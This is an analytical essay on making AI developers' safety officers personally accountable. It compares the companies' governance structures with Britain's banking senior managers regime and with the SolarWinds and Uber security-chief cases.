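Google DeepMind divides the work among several people. Under its February 2025 framework, internal bodies review and approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. These include an AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg led in 2025, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer co-chaired. Their power to approve the response makes them more than advisory, but each member can later say that the others outvoted them or that they relied on a colleague who knew the subject better. Personal liability would probably require Google to give one executive the councils' power to refuse a plan.

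Meta's framework from the same month leaves risk decisions to senior decision-makers, without creating a named post. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls most of the shareholder votes, so a safety executive he overruled could expect little help from the board.

That problem is worse at xAI. Its 2025 framework planned to assign "risk owners" to kinds of danger such as weapons and cyberattacks. In February 2026, xAI merged into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, with about 82% of the votes after the share offering and the power to choose the directors. A risk owner with clear duties could still have nobody independent to appeal to. Investors have also had trouble finding out who remains at xAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork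 Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026), a shareholder group complained that SpaceX's filing omitted an exodus of xAI co-founders after the merger.

| Company | Post and latest known holder | Power over a release | Who can overrule | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024 | Approves jointly with the chief executive | No rule for a disagreement; board and trust must also approve some reports | Sends each approved report, jointly with the chief executive |
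| OpenAI | Head of preparedness; Dylan Scandinaro, appointed February 2026 | Runs the technical work | Chief executive; board can reverse | A board committee oversees the process |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group; senior staff | Recommends | Chief executive; board can reverse | The same committee |
| Google DeepMind | Safety councils; Shane Legg led one in 2025 | Councils approve response plans | Presumably Google's top management | None stated |
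| Meta | No named post; senior decision-makers | Decide collectively | Mark Zuckerberg | None stated |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Risk owners for particular dangers; no names given | None stated | Elon Musk | None stated |

Published frameworks mostly leave out to whom these people report. None seems to require a signature like the one in SB 1047.

### Who has held the posts

Anthropic has given its safety officer post to co-founders. Sam McCandlish held it first, after the company published its original policy in September 2023. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over when the policy changed in October 2024. AI Productivity reports that the company was then also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work across teams. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will together control a special share with 50.1% of the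 votes on most matters. A co-founder such as Kaplan is therefore much harder for a chief executive to push aside than a hired compliance manager.

A co-founder also has strong personal reasons to want the company to succeed, which makes an independent check from the board more valuable. The trust will elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, so on paper the officer could take a dispute to people the founders did not choose. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the founders and employees can together overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

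OpenAI's post has changed hands more often. The company created its preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry. TechCrunch reports that it moved him to work on AI reasoning less than a year later. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024. By April 2025 he had left the post to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. He explained that he had not written code for eleven years and had lost touch with hands-on work.

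In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness at a salary of about $550,000, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, as Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reported on February 3. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes his warning of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from advanced AI. Senior staff were leaving OpenAI at the time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* describes internal projects that struggled to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals, and researchers who doubted the future of long-term work there.

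The people who left in open protest were researchers who did not hold safety officer posts. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future models, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Coxon said AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

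Candela's stated reason for leaving the post was unrelated to legal risk, and none of OpenAI's three heads of preparedness faced the personal penalties that a new law might create. Their tenures are still a useful baseline for judging such a law. The first two did not stay much longer than nine months, so if Congress made the head personally liable and the next one left after nine months, that departure alone would be weak evidence for critics who blamed the law.

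Short tenures also make fault harder to assign. Scandinaro inherited tests, staff and unfinished models from a period when OpenAI seems to have had no permanent head of preparedness. A fair rule would give a new officer time to examine what they had taken over, as the tribunal in effect did for John Pottage at UBS. It would also have to specify who is responsible while the post is empty. At OpenAI the obvious candidate is the chief executive, who already makes the final decision.

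### Who would pay an officer's penalty

Anthropic's October 2026 filing includes an indemnification agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Companies that go public usually sign such agreements with their directors and executive officers. A safety officer below that level might have weaker protection than a chief executive who overruled them.

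Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, fines and settlements in cases brought by outsiders, such as a regulator. The officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served, or at least did not oppose, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. An officer who carelessly failed to check a test could often meet these conditions, but one who lied about it would struggle to. The company could therefore cover many of the fines for negligence, unless a new AI law restricted such payments.

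The promise also depends on the company's ability to pay. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing warns of a catastrophic incident exceeding insurers' capacity. The filing also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays claims against a company's leaders. The company might therefore be unable to pay after the kind of disaster that prompts an officer's prosecution. The article also mentions "uncapped indemnities", but these could be promises to customers or business partners, so they are not evidence of unlimited protection for officers.

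SpaceX's officers have more protection from shareholders. Texas, where the company is incorporated, shields officers from liability unless they committed fraud or intentional misconduct, exceeded the company's legal powers or knowingly broke the law. It also lets companies restrict suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, and SpaceX has done so. Two Nevada companies helped carry out the xAI merger, and *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (The D&O Diary, 2026) describes similar limits on officers' liability in Nevada. If an xAI risk owner neglected a safety test, shareholders would therefore have little chance of making that person pay, and any personal penalty would probably have to come from a regulator or prosecutor. Neither state's rules would prevent Congress from creating a federal penalty for careless safety work.

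## Britain's senior managers regime for banks

Since March 2016, British banks have had to tell their regulators which senior person is responsible for each important part of the business. If that part breaks the rules, the regulators can fine or ban the person for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime is the closest existing model for a law that would make AI developers name a safety officer and punish negligence. Most of the managers and supervisors who work under the regime speak well of it, but regulators have imposed very few penalties, and the government is now cutting the regime back.

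### How bankers escaped blame

The cost of rescuing British banks after 2007 peaked at £133 billion in cash, yet hardly any senior bankers were penalised. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of ten MPs and peers, concluded that top bankers had dodged responsibility "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making."

Under the older rules, regulators vetted people before they took certain jobs, but in practice nobody gave those people clear areas of responsibility. As a result, they could avoid blame by pointing to collective decisions, and the commission called this protection an "accountability firewall".

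The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed that every key responsibility in a bank should belong to one senior individual, even when that person delegated the work or shared the decision with a committee. It also recommended that banks hold back some bonuses for up to ten years and that reckless management become a crime. Parliament later created a narrower offence, which applies only if a manager's decision causes the bank to fail.

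The commission also asked for the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and better protection of their independence. It saw that some executives who understood the risks best had been cut off from the board or lacked the status to speak up. An AI safety officer, such as Anthropic's, who has no guaranteed private access to the directors could have the same problem.

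### Putting names to responsibilities

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works.

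The regulators designate certain roles at a bank as senior management functions. These include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of the board and its audit, risk and pay committees. The bank must divide a set of "prescribed responsibilities", such as outsourcing and whistleblowing, among the people who hold these roles.

The bank then checks that each candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and asks the regulators for approval. It must get references covering the previous six years, so that a banker with a bad record cannot move to another firm unnoticed. The PRA interviews about 5% of candidates. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone, but a firm can withdraw an application that seems to be going badly.

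Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. The bank combines information about all its managers in a responsibilities map, so that a supervisor can spot gaps or overlaps. A similar map for OpenAI would have to state whether the chief executive or the head of preparedness answered for the safety of a release.

The regulators can punish a careless manager in two ways. They can use the duty of responsibility in section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which applies when the firm has broken a requirement in the manager's area. They can also enforce their own conduct rules, which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it compliant with regulation, to delegate with care, and to disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

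What counts as reasonable depends partly on the firm's size and complexity. Managers may delegate, but the PRA looks at whether they arranged the delegation properly and supervised it. Under this standard, an AI safety officer could rely on a team of testers but could not simply assume that they had done the tests.

Employers must certify once a year that less senior staff who could do serious harm in their jobs are fit for the work. These staff do not need a regulator's approval.

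### Why the burden of proof stayed with the regulator

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted to go further and reverse the burden of proof. Once regulators had won a case against a bank, the responsible manager would have had to show that he or she took all reasonable steps. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) questioned whether this would be compatible with the Human Rights Act. If prosecutors also brought criminal charges over the same failure, the reversal could conflict with the presumption of innocence.

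Parliament nevertheless enacted a version of the reversal of the burden of proof. In October 2015, ministers decided to drop it. They planned to extend the regime from banks to the whole financial industry, including many small firms, and argued that the reversal would be disproportionate there. In 2016, Parliament put the burden of proof on the regulators.

The change matters most when records are poor. Under a reversed burden, a manager who took a sensible step but cannot prove it may lose. Managers would be safest documenting every meeting and phone call, so the reversal would probably have increased the defensive paperwork that critics of personal liability worry about. But a regulator that has to prove its case may struggle against an executive who kept few notes. An AI law could reduce both problems by requiring a few specific records, such as who reviewed the test results before a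 release, and leaving the burden of proof with the regulator.

### Abarca and the supplier's letter

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had split from Lloyds but still used its computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build with outside suppliers. Abarca had previously run the Spanish part of SABIS.

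The move took place over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some of the trouble lasted for months.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) focuses on how Abarca satisfied himself that SABIS was ready. In a letter on April 5, SABIS said it was confident in the platform and referred to assurances from its own suppliers. Some of these were expectations rather than statements about finished work, and some came with caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined the assurances critically. In a single paragraph of his attestation supporting the move, he told colleagues that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. The board's papers did not include the letter.

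Abarca had also not made TSB formally reassess SABIS's capacity after earlier, smaller transfers ran into difficulty. The PRA decided that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. It accepted that he had been instrumental in postponing the original November 2017 date and had believed throughout that the bank would not move until it was ready. His good intentions were not a defence because the case was about carelessness.

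The documents made it fairly clear that Abarca was responsible for the migration. His statement of responsibilities covered the programme, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that it would cause instability. However, Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the PRA punished him for assurances he had personally given. The case therefore does not settle whether a manager would be liable for failings further down the organisation.

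The PRA set his fine at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It published the decision on April 13, 2023, almost five years after the failed migration. The PRA and FCA had together fined TSB £48.65 million the previous December, about 600 times his reduced fine.

A safety officer could easily repeat Abarca's mistake. Suppose an outside evaluator writes that it expects to finish its biological weapons tests before a model's release, and the officer tells the board that the tests are on track. If nobody ever runs them, the officer has not lied and would probably not be guilty under a certification law modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley. A British-style regulator could still ask why the officer did not get the results.

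### Staley and the misleading letter

The central issue in the case of Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, was honesty. In 2019 Barclays told the FCA, in a letter Staley approved, that he and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were not close and that their contact had ended well before Staley joined the bank in December 2015. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends in emails, and the two were in touch days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

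Staley challenged the FCA's decision at the Upper Tribunal, which ruled against him on June 26, 2025. It agreed that he had acted recklessly and found that he had a clear motive for playing down the relationship. He is banned from senior management roles in the financial industry. The tribunal reduced the proposed £1.8 million fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since refused to let him receive deferred shares. The regulators had already fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter.

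The official summary of the Upper Tribunal's decision in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) describes the issue as Staley's failure to correct inaccurate statements in a letter from his employer. The case is a useful precedent for AI disclosure because California's SB 53 does not penalize an executive who knowingly leaves the company's false safety statement uncorrected. A personal duty to be open with the regulator would make that executive liable without requiring them to sign every document.

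Barclays could withhold the shares because it had not yet paid them out. AI developers also pay senior staff partly in equity, so a board that kept the right to cancel some of it could punish a safety officer, or a chief executive who misled one, without waiting for a court.

### Many investigations, few sanctions

Cases like Abarca's and Staley's are unusual. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations between March 2016 and September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reports that by 2023 the number of investigations had risen to 64, but only one enforcement action had been completed and more than half of the cases were still open.

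The FCA later published its own figures for senior managers in *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request. It closed 32 investigations from 2022 to 2024. Two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. The FCA excluded the other two because it had dropped the possible breaches of the regime during those investigations. None of the closed cases led to a ban, and 23 investigations were still open.

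These numbers exclude PRA cases, such as the one against Abarca, and Staley's ban, which came later. Even so, most investigated managers have escaped formal punishment. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether this is because most managers behave reasonably, because regulators open weak cases, or because it is hard to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

Even someone whom the FCA eventually clears may spend years explaining a possible breach to employers. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025) found that the 101 FCA investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. In the same nine months, the FCA opened seven cases against senior managers, including three chief executives. Ashurst suspects that most of the seven work at smaller firms, although Parliament had larger ones in mind after the banking crisis.

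The PRA does not regard enforcement as the main purpose of the regime. When its supervisors find a problem, they increasingly ask the bank to name the senior manager who will fix it. About 70% of supervisors in an internal survey said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A named manager has a reason to act long before anyone mentions a fine, although this incentive may weaken if managers learn that regulators almost never impose fines.

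### What managers report and what regulators measured

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed 140 of the firms it regulates, and about 120 answered. Among senior managers, 94% said that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 96% of the firms' governance teams agreed. Firms gave examples such as better handovers between executives and clearer board responsibilities.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the firms concerned, but a balanced sample of that size can still give a fair picture. I am more concerned that the PRA was surveying firms it regulates, whose senior managers need the PRA's approval to do their jobs. The PRA itself warned that the results of such a survey call for caution.

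The Banking Standards Board asked a less exposed group, the employees of its member banks, whether senior leaders took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The PRA reports that agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is encouraging, but over the same period the mix of employees changed and banks were adapting to other reforms.

Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 16 notifications about senior managers, across roughly 7,850 senior manager posts. The PRA thought the number modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to notify. The number could be low because senior managers behave well or because firms avoid calling a problem a breach.

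Pay data are also inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut someone's bonus. Separate pay rules already required such cuts, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything.

There seems to be no published study that compares misconduct at firms inside and outside the regime. The regime's staggered start would have helped with such a comparison, since banks joined in 2016, insurers came fully under the rules in 2018 and most other financial firms followed in 2019. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, assesses the regime as legislation and describes its move away from collective responsibility.

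### Complaints about paperwork and recruitment

Firms complain mainly about administration. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which summarises 58 responses to a consultation, large firms describe thousands of annual fitness assessments that involve managers, compliance teams and human resources staff. Some think the resulting certificate has become a formality. Others object to rewriting statements of responsibilities when someone's reporting line changes or a colleague provides temporary cover.

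The law requires most of this paperwork. That matters for AI because a legislature can remove a useless annual certificate without changing personal liability. The consultation offers much less evidence about records that managers keep to protect themselves. Its respondents were also mostly financial firms and their trade associations, which had an interest in lighter rules.

There is better evidence of defensiveness in hiring. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference, and employees in turn were sensitive about such comments. It worried that firms might be using references too punitively. A similar system in an AI company could make staff reluctant to admit a failed test or a mistaken risk estimate.

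Most firms told the PRA in 2020 that the regime had not stopped them from recruiting the people they needed. Some had trouble attracting IT and digital specialists, partly because these specialists were in high demand and partly because they were unfamiliar with the regime. Several firms later told the Treasury that individual accountability deterred candidates from the United States. Frontier AI developers recruit from much the same pool, so they could find recruitment harder than the average bank did. But nobody has counted the candidates who turned down a job because of the regime.

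Complaints about delay are weaker than they were. Regulators have three months to decide on an application, and the government wants to cut this to two. The FCA (2026) reports that the PRA already decides 98% of its applications within two months.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government opened its consultation in July 2025 and, with the regulators, set a target of halving the regime's administrative burden. The first changes began in April 2026 and cover matters such as criminal record checks, temporary appointments and updates to statements of responsibilities. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) calls them "just tweaks".

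The Financial Services and Markets Bill would go further by removing the annual certification system from the statute and letting the regulators decide what should replace it. The regulators could also let firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval, but the people in those jobs would remain fully subject to the regime. According to the UK Parliament's page on the *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), the bill reached the House of Commons in September 2026 and had not become law by late November.

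In October, the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announced proposals to significantly reduce the number of roles that face enhanced checks. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that company-led notifications might let unsuitable people through.

The bill would also repeal the statutory duty to report disciplinary action, leaving the regulators to write their own rule. If they asked for fewer reports, firms would save some work, but the regulators would lose one of the few measures of what managers actually do. That would make it even harder to find out whether personal accountability improves conduct.

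Britain's reforms reduce the vetting and form-filling around senior managers but keep the regime's central idea, their personal responsibility. After ten years, the government evidently thinks it can hold them responsible without as much administration.

### Who answers for a bank's AI

The regulators considered creating a separate prescribed responsibility for AI. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) reports that most of the feedback opposed this and that the regulators decided to rely on existing managers. The person in charge of retail lending therefore answers for the AI that makes lending decisions, even if a technology team bought or built it.

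Making the managers of each area responsible for its AI risks avoids two problems with appointing a single AI officer. That officer would need to understand lending, fraud detection and customer service, and the managers of those areas could treat the risks as somebody else's problem. The EU's code of practice for AI developers takes the same approach.

The senior managers regime gets harder to apply as AI becomes more independent. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, warned that people who only monitor an AI system may struggle to show that they had meaningful control over it, and so that they took reasonable steps. The review called for more guidance from the regulators, but none of the responses to it called for a different accountability model.

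This difficulty would be more serious at a frontier developer, whose staff may not know why a model behaves as it does and whose agents may act faster than anyone can review. It would be unfair to punish an officer for failing to predict every action, and fairer to ask whether they limited the model's access, arranged monitoring and stopped the work when warnings appeared.

### What an AI law could borrow

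Other countries have adopted parts of the British model. The PRA lists versions in Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Ireland. Hong Kong requires securities firms to name managers in charge of core functions, but this requirement did not create a new liability for them. Australia's original regime for banks disciplined executives through disqualification and lost bonuses, but did not fine them directly. Ireland's version, which began in 2024, is closer to Britain's and includes a duty to take reasonable steps.

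Some parts of the regime would work at an AI developer that needs no licence, while others depend on a regulator that can keep people out of the industry.

| Part of the British regime | Could a frontier AI law copy it without a licensing regulator? |
|---|---|
| Statement of responsibilities and map | Yes; the developer could file them with a state or federal office |
| Duty to be open with the regulator | Yes, if some public body can ask questions |
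| Deferred pay | Yes, by statute or contract |
| Approval before appointment | No; somebody would have to set standards and judge candidates |
| Reasonable steps | Partly; an enforcer would need standards to judge them against |
| Ban from senior roles | Only with a new power to stop developers appointing the person |

The "reasonable steps" requirement would be the hardest part of the regime to adapt to AI developers. The PRA judged Abarca against its own outsourcing rules and published expectations of senior managers. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, and if officers were judged against those, developers could respond by promising less. Minimum duties set by an outside body, such as completing specified tests before a release, would make that harder.

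A ban could be easier to evade in AI than in banking. Staley cannot take another senior job in British finance because the regulators control entry to those jobs. A banned AI safety officer could move to a developer below the legal threshold or do similar work under another title. Congress could forbid large developers to give a banned officer any authority over releases, whatever the officer's title.

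AI developers would also lack the everyday supervision that banks receive. Much of the benefit that the PRA claims comes from supervisors who know a bank, ask which manager is responsible for a problem and check later whether it has been fixed. The standing federal examiners that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes could do this for AI. New York might have such supervision sooner, because its new AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. The office could start by asking each large developer for a responsibilities map, then use the maps to judge whether personal penalties would fall on people with the power to prevent a breach.

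## Two security chiefs in court: SolarWinds and Uber

The United States has no equivalent of the senior managers regime for technology companies, so American authorities used general fraud and obstruction laws to pursue two corporate security chiefs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Timothy Brown of the software company SolarWinds in 2023 and dropped the case two years later without a trial. A jury convicted Uber's Joseph Sullivan in 2022, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. Hackers had broken into both companies, but the claims that held up in court concerned what the two men had said about security or had hidden.

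Security chiefs and AI safety officers have much in common. Both depend on engineers who usually report to someone else, and neither can promise that nothing will go wrong. Both also write frank memos about weaknesses while their employers publish reassuring descriptions of the safeguards.

### The website and the slides

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an Orion update, which gave them potential access to thousands of customers. SolarWinds discovered the attack that December. *SolarWinds Dismissed*, a lawyers' account of the case by Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, notes that the attack is widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

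The SEC sued the company and Brown in October 2023. It had never before brought a cybersecurity case against an individual security chief. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which filed a brief supporting the defendants, says the SEC had also never charged intentional fraud in a case about cybersecurity disclosures. The SEC asked the court to fine Brown and bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

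The case centred on a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had put on its website before it went public in 2018. The company used the statement to tell customers that it followed a federal cybersecurity framework, developed its software securely, gave employees only the access their jobs required and enforced complex passwords. The SEC alleged that Brown, then vice president for security and architecture, was responsible for the statement and sent it to customers.

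The SEC contrasted this page with the company's internal documents. In a 2018 presentation, an engineer called the remote access system "not very secure" and warned that an intruder could do almost anything before the company noticed. That October, the month of the share sale, Brown wrote in his own presentation that critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state". In 2019 he described access to critical systems as "inappropriate". The SEC also alleged that the password to a server that distributed the company's software was "solarwinds123".

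The SEC used these documents to show scienter. It argued that Brown had written or read warnings that contradicted the public page, so he either knew the page was misleading or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. It also attributed his state of mind to the company. The agency did not have to prove that the false statements had helped the hackers, because it alleged that investors had bought shares without knowing how weak the security was.

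A federal judge in Texas had accepted similar reasoning in 2022, when he let shareholders sue Brown over the same page. SolarWinds settled that case for $26 million.

### What Judge Engelmayer kept and dismissed

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case on the defendants' motion. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so Engelmayer did not decide whether Brown had misled anyone.

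The judge let the SEC continue with its fraud claims over what the Security Statement said about access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had written the page for customers, but anyone could read it, and he treated it as part of the "total mix of information" available to the public, including investors. The company's statements were specific enough to be true or false, and the SEC had alleged wide gaps between them and the company's practices. He also thought the SEC had alleged enough to show scienter, because Brown knew of the internal evidence that contradicted the page.

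Engelmayer ruled that the press releases, blog posts and podcasts were too vague to support a fraud claim. In some of them, Brown or the company had said that SolarWinds placed a premium on security. The judge classed such remarks as "corporate puffery", meaning statements too general for any reasonable investor to rely on.

The SEC also challenged the risk warnings in the company's filings, where SolarWinds had told investors that its systems were vulnerable to nation-state hackers. The SEC argued that the company should have described the specific weaknesses its staff had found. Engelmayer considered the warnings stark enough and pointed out that a more detailed list could help attackers. He also did not think SolarWinds had to rewrite the warnings after two customers reported suspicious activity in 2020, because the company had not yet worked out the cause.

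Engelmayer was similarly forgiving about the company's first public report of the attack, which it filed within days of learning about the malicious code. The SEC objected that the report left out attacks on particular customers that SolarWinds already knew about. Engelmayer took into account that the company was still investigating when it filed the report, and he criticised the SEC for relying on hindsight.

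Two claims concerned the company's procedures. Listed companies must have disclosure controls, a system for getting important information to the executives who decide what to publish. SolarWinds staff had misclassified two incidents, so senior managers did not consider them properly. Engelmayer would not infer "systemic deficiencies" from those two mistakes.

The other procedural claim mattered most for individual liability. A federal law requires listed companies to maintain "internal accounting controls", including controls over access to their assets. The SEC argued that source code and databases were assets, so a company with poor cybersecurity could break this law without saying anything false. It accused Brown of aiding and abetting the violation. Engelmayer objected that this reading could let the SEC regulate the padlocks on storage sheds. He held that the law covers controls over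 financial transactions and records.

If Engelmayer had agreed with the SEC, the agency could have applied the same argument to a listed AI developer that guarded its model weights badly. The weights may well be the company's most valuable asset, but under his reading a failure to secure them is not an accounting violation. The SEC would need to find a misleading statement about how the company protected them.

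### How the case against Brown ended

In April 2025 the defendants asked Engelmayer to decide the rest of the case without a trial. By then the two sides had exchanged evidence, and the SEC had made damaging concessions. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had used the federal framework during the relevant period, assigned access by employees' roles and enforced password complexity.

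The surviving part of the case was about the last two practices. The concessions did not settle it, because a company can have a password rule that many employees ignore. But after them, the SEC would have had to prove that the exceptions were common enough to make the page misleading.

On July 2 the parties told the judge they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On November 20 the SEC agreed to dismiss its remaining claims with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. Brown and SolarWinds admitted no wrongdoing and gave up only their own potential claims against the government over the litigation.

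In its announcement, the SEC (2025) gave no reason for the dismissal beyond "the exercise of its discretion" and added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Because of the dismissal, no court decided whether the Security Statement was false, or what Brown believed about it. Other judges may find Engelmayer's 2024 opinion persuasive but do not have to follow it. A future SEC could sue another security chief on the theory that Engelmayer allowed to proceed.

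The SEC might pursue another security chief even without a change of leadership. *SEC Dismisses SolarWinds Lawsuit*, legal advice for security chiefs by Reynolds, Ravi and colleagues, notes that the current commissioners still intend to pursue individuals when they find a viable fraud case. It also warns that any public statement, even one outside a formal filing, can expose a security chief to liability, and that private shareholders can sue over it too.

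Companies now have to make more of these statements. Since December 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk and what expertise the responsible managers have. A theft of model weights from a listed AI developer would probably be material.

An officer's liability can also depend on their role in the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person or company with "ultimate authority" over a statement makes it under the main antifraud rule. An AI safety officer who drafts a framework for the chief executive's approval might therefore not be liable as its maker. However, the Court held in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) that someone who knowingly spreads another person's false statement to defraud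 investors can still be liable for taking part in the scheme. The SEC, unlike private investors, can also sue people for aiding a fraud.

### Uber's second breach

Sullivan's case began with an investigation he inherited. In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly visible code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and used it to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, began investigating Uber's data security.

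Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor in a unit that handled computer hacking, as chief security officer in 2015. In August 2016 he also became the company's deputy general counsel. He was closely involved with the FTC, according to the appeals judge McKeown (2025) in *USA v. Sullivan*. He gave its staff a presentation on Uber's security programme, testified about encryption and supervised at least two of the company's official statements.

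In November 2016, ten days after testifying, Sullivan learned that hackers had breached Uber again. They had found the same type of key, this time in Uber's private GitHub account, and downloaded unencrypted files containing the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that the hackers also took the personal details of 57 million customers.

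Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme. Companies use these programmes to reward outsiders who report security flaws, but the hackers had taken the data and wanted money to keep quiet. In return for the payment, they promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement, which Sullivan helped draft and which presented the hack as "research". They first signed under pseudonyms, and Uber had them sign again under their real names once it had identified them.

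Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel about these developments, although he assured other employees that he had. He also did not correct the company's earlier statements to the FTC about encryption, and he approved new ones, even though the breach had just shown that some of the data was unencrypted. He and his team recognised that the breach would look bad in light of what Uber had already told the agency.

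Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick as chief executive in 2017. Sullivan told Khosrowshahi about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. He also left out the size of the payment and misstated its timing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC then withdrew from its provisional settlement with Uber and prepared a stricter one.

Prosecutors argued that the secrecy had also harmed people outside Uber, because the hackers went on to break into Lynda.com, an online training company.

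### The conviction and the appeals

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which is concealing a serious crime committed by someone else. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024) calls the prosecution the first criminal case against a corporate official over the handling of a hack. The government had dropped three wire fraud counts before trial.

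Uber avoided prosecution by signing an agreement with the government in which it admitted that its staff had hidden the breach from the FTC. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, though he had known about the deal with the hackers. Critics of personal liability worry that companies will use a named officer as a scapegoat, and they can fairly cite this difference in treatment. However, Sullivan had dealt with the FTC himself, and his own false statements made the case against him much easier to prove.

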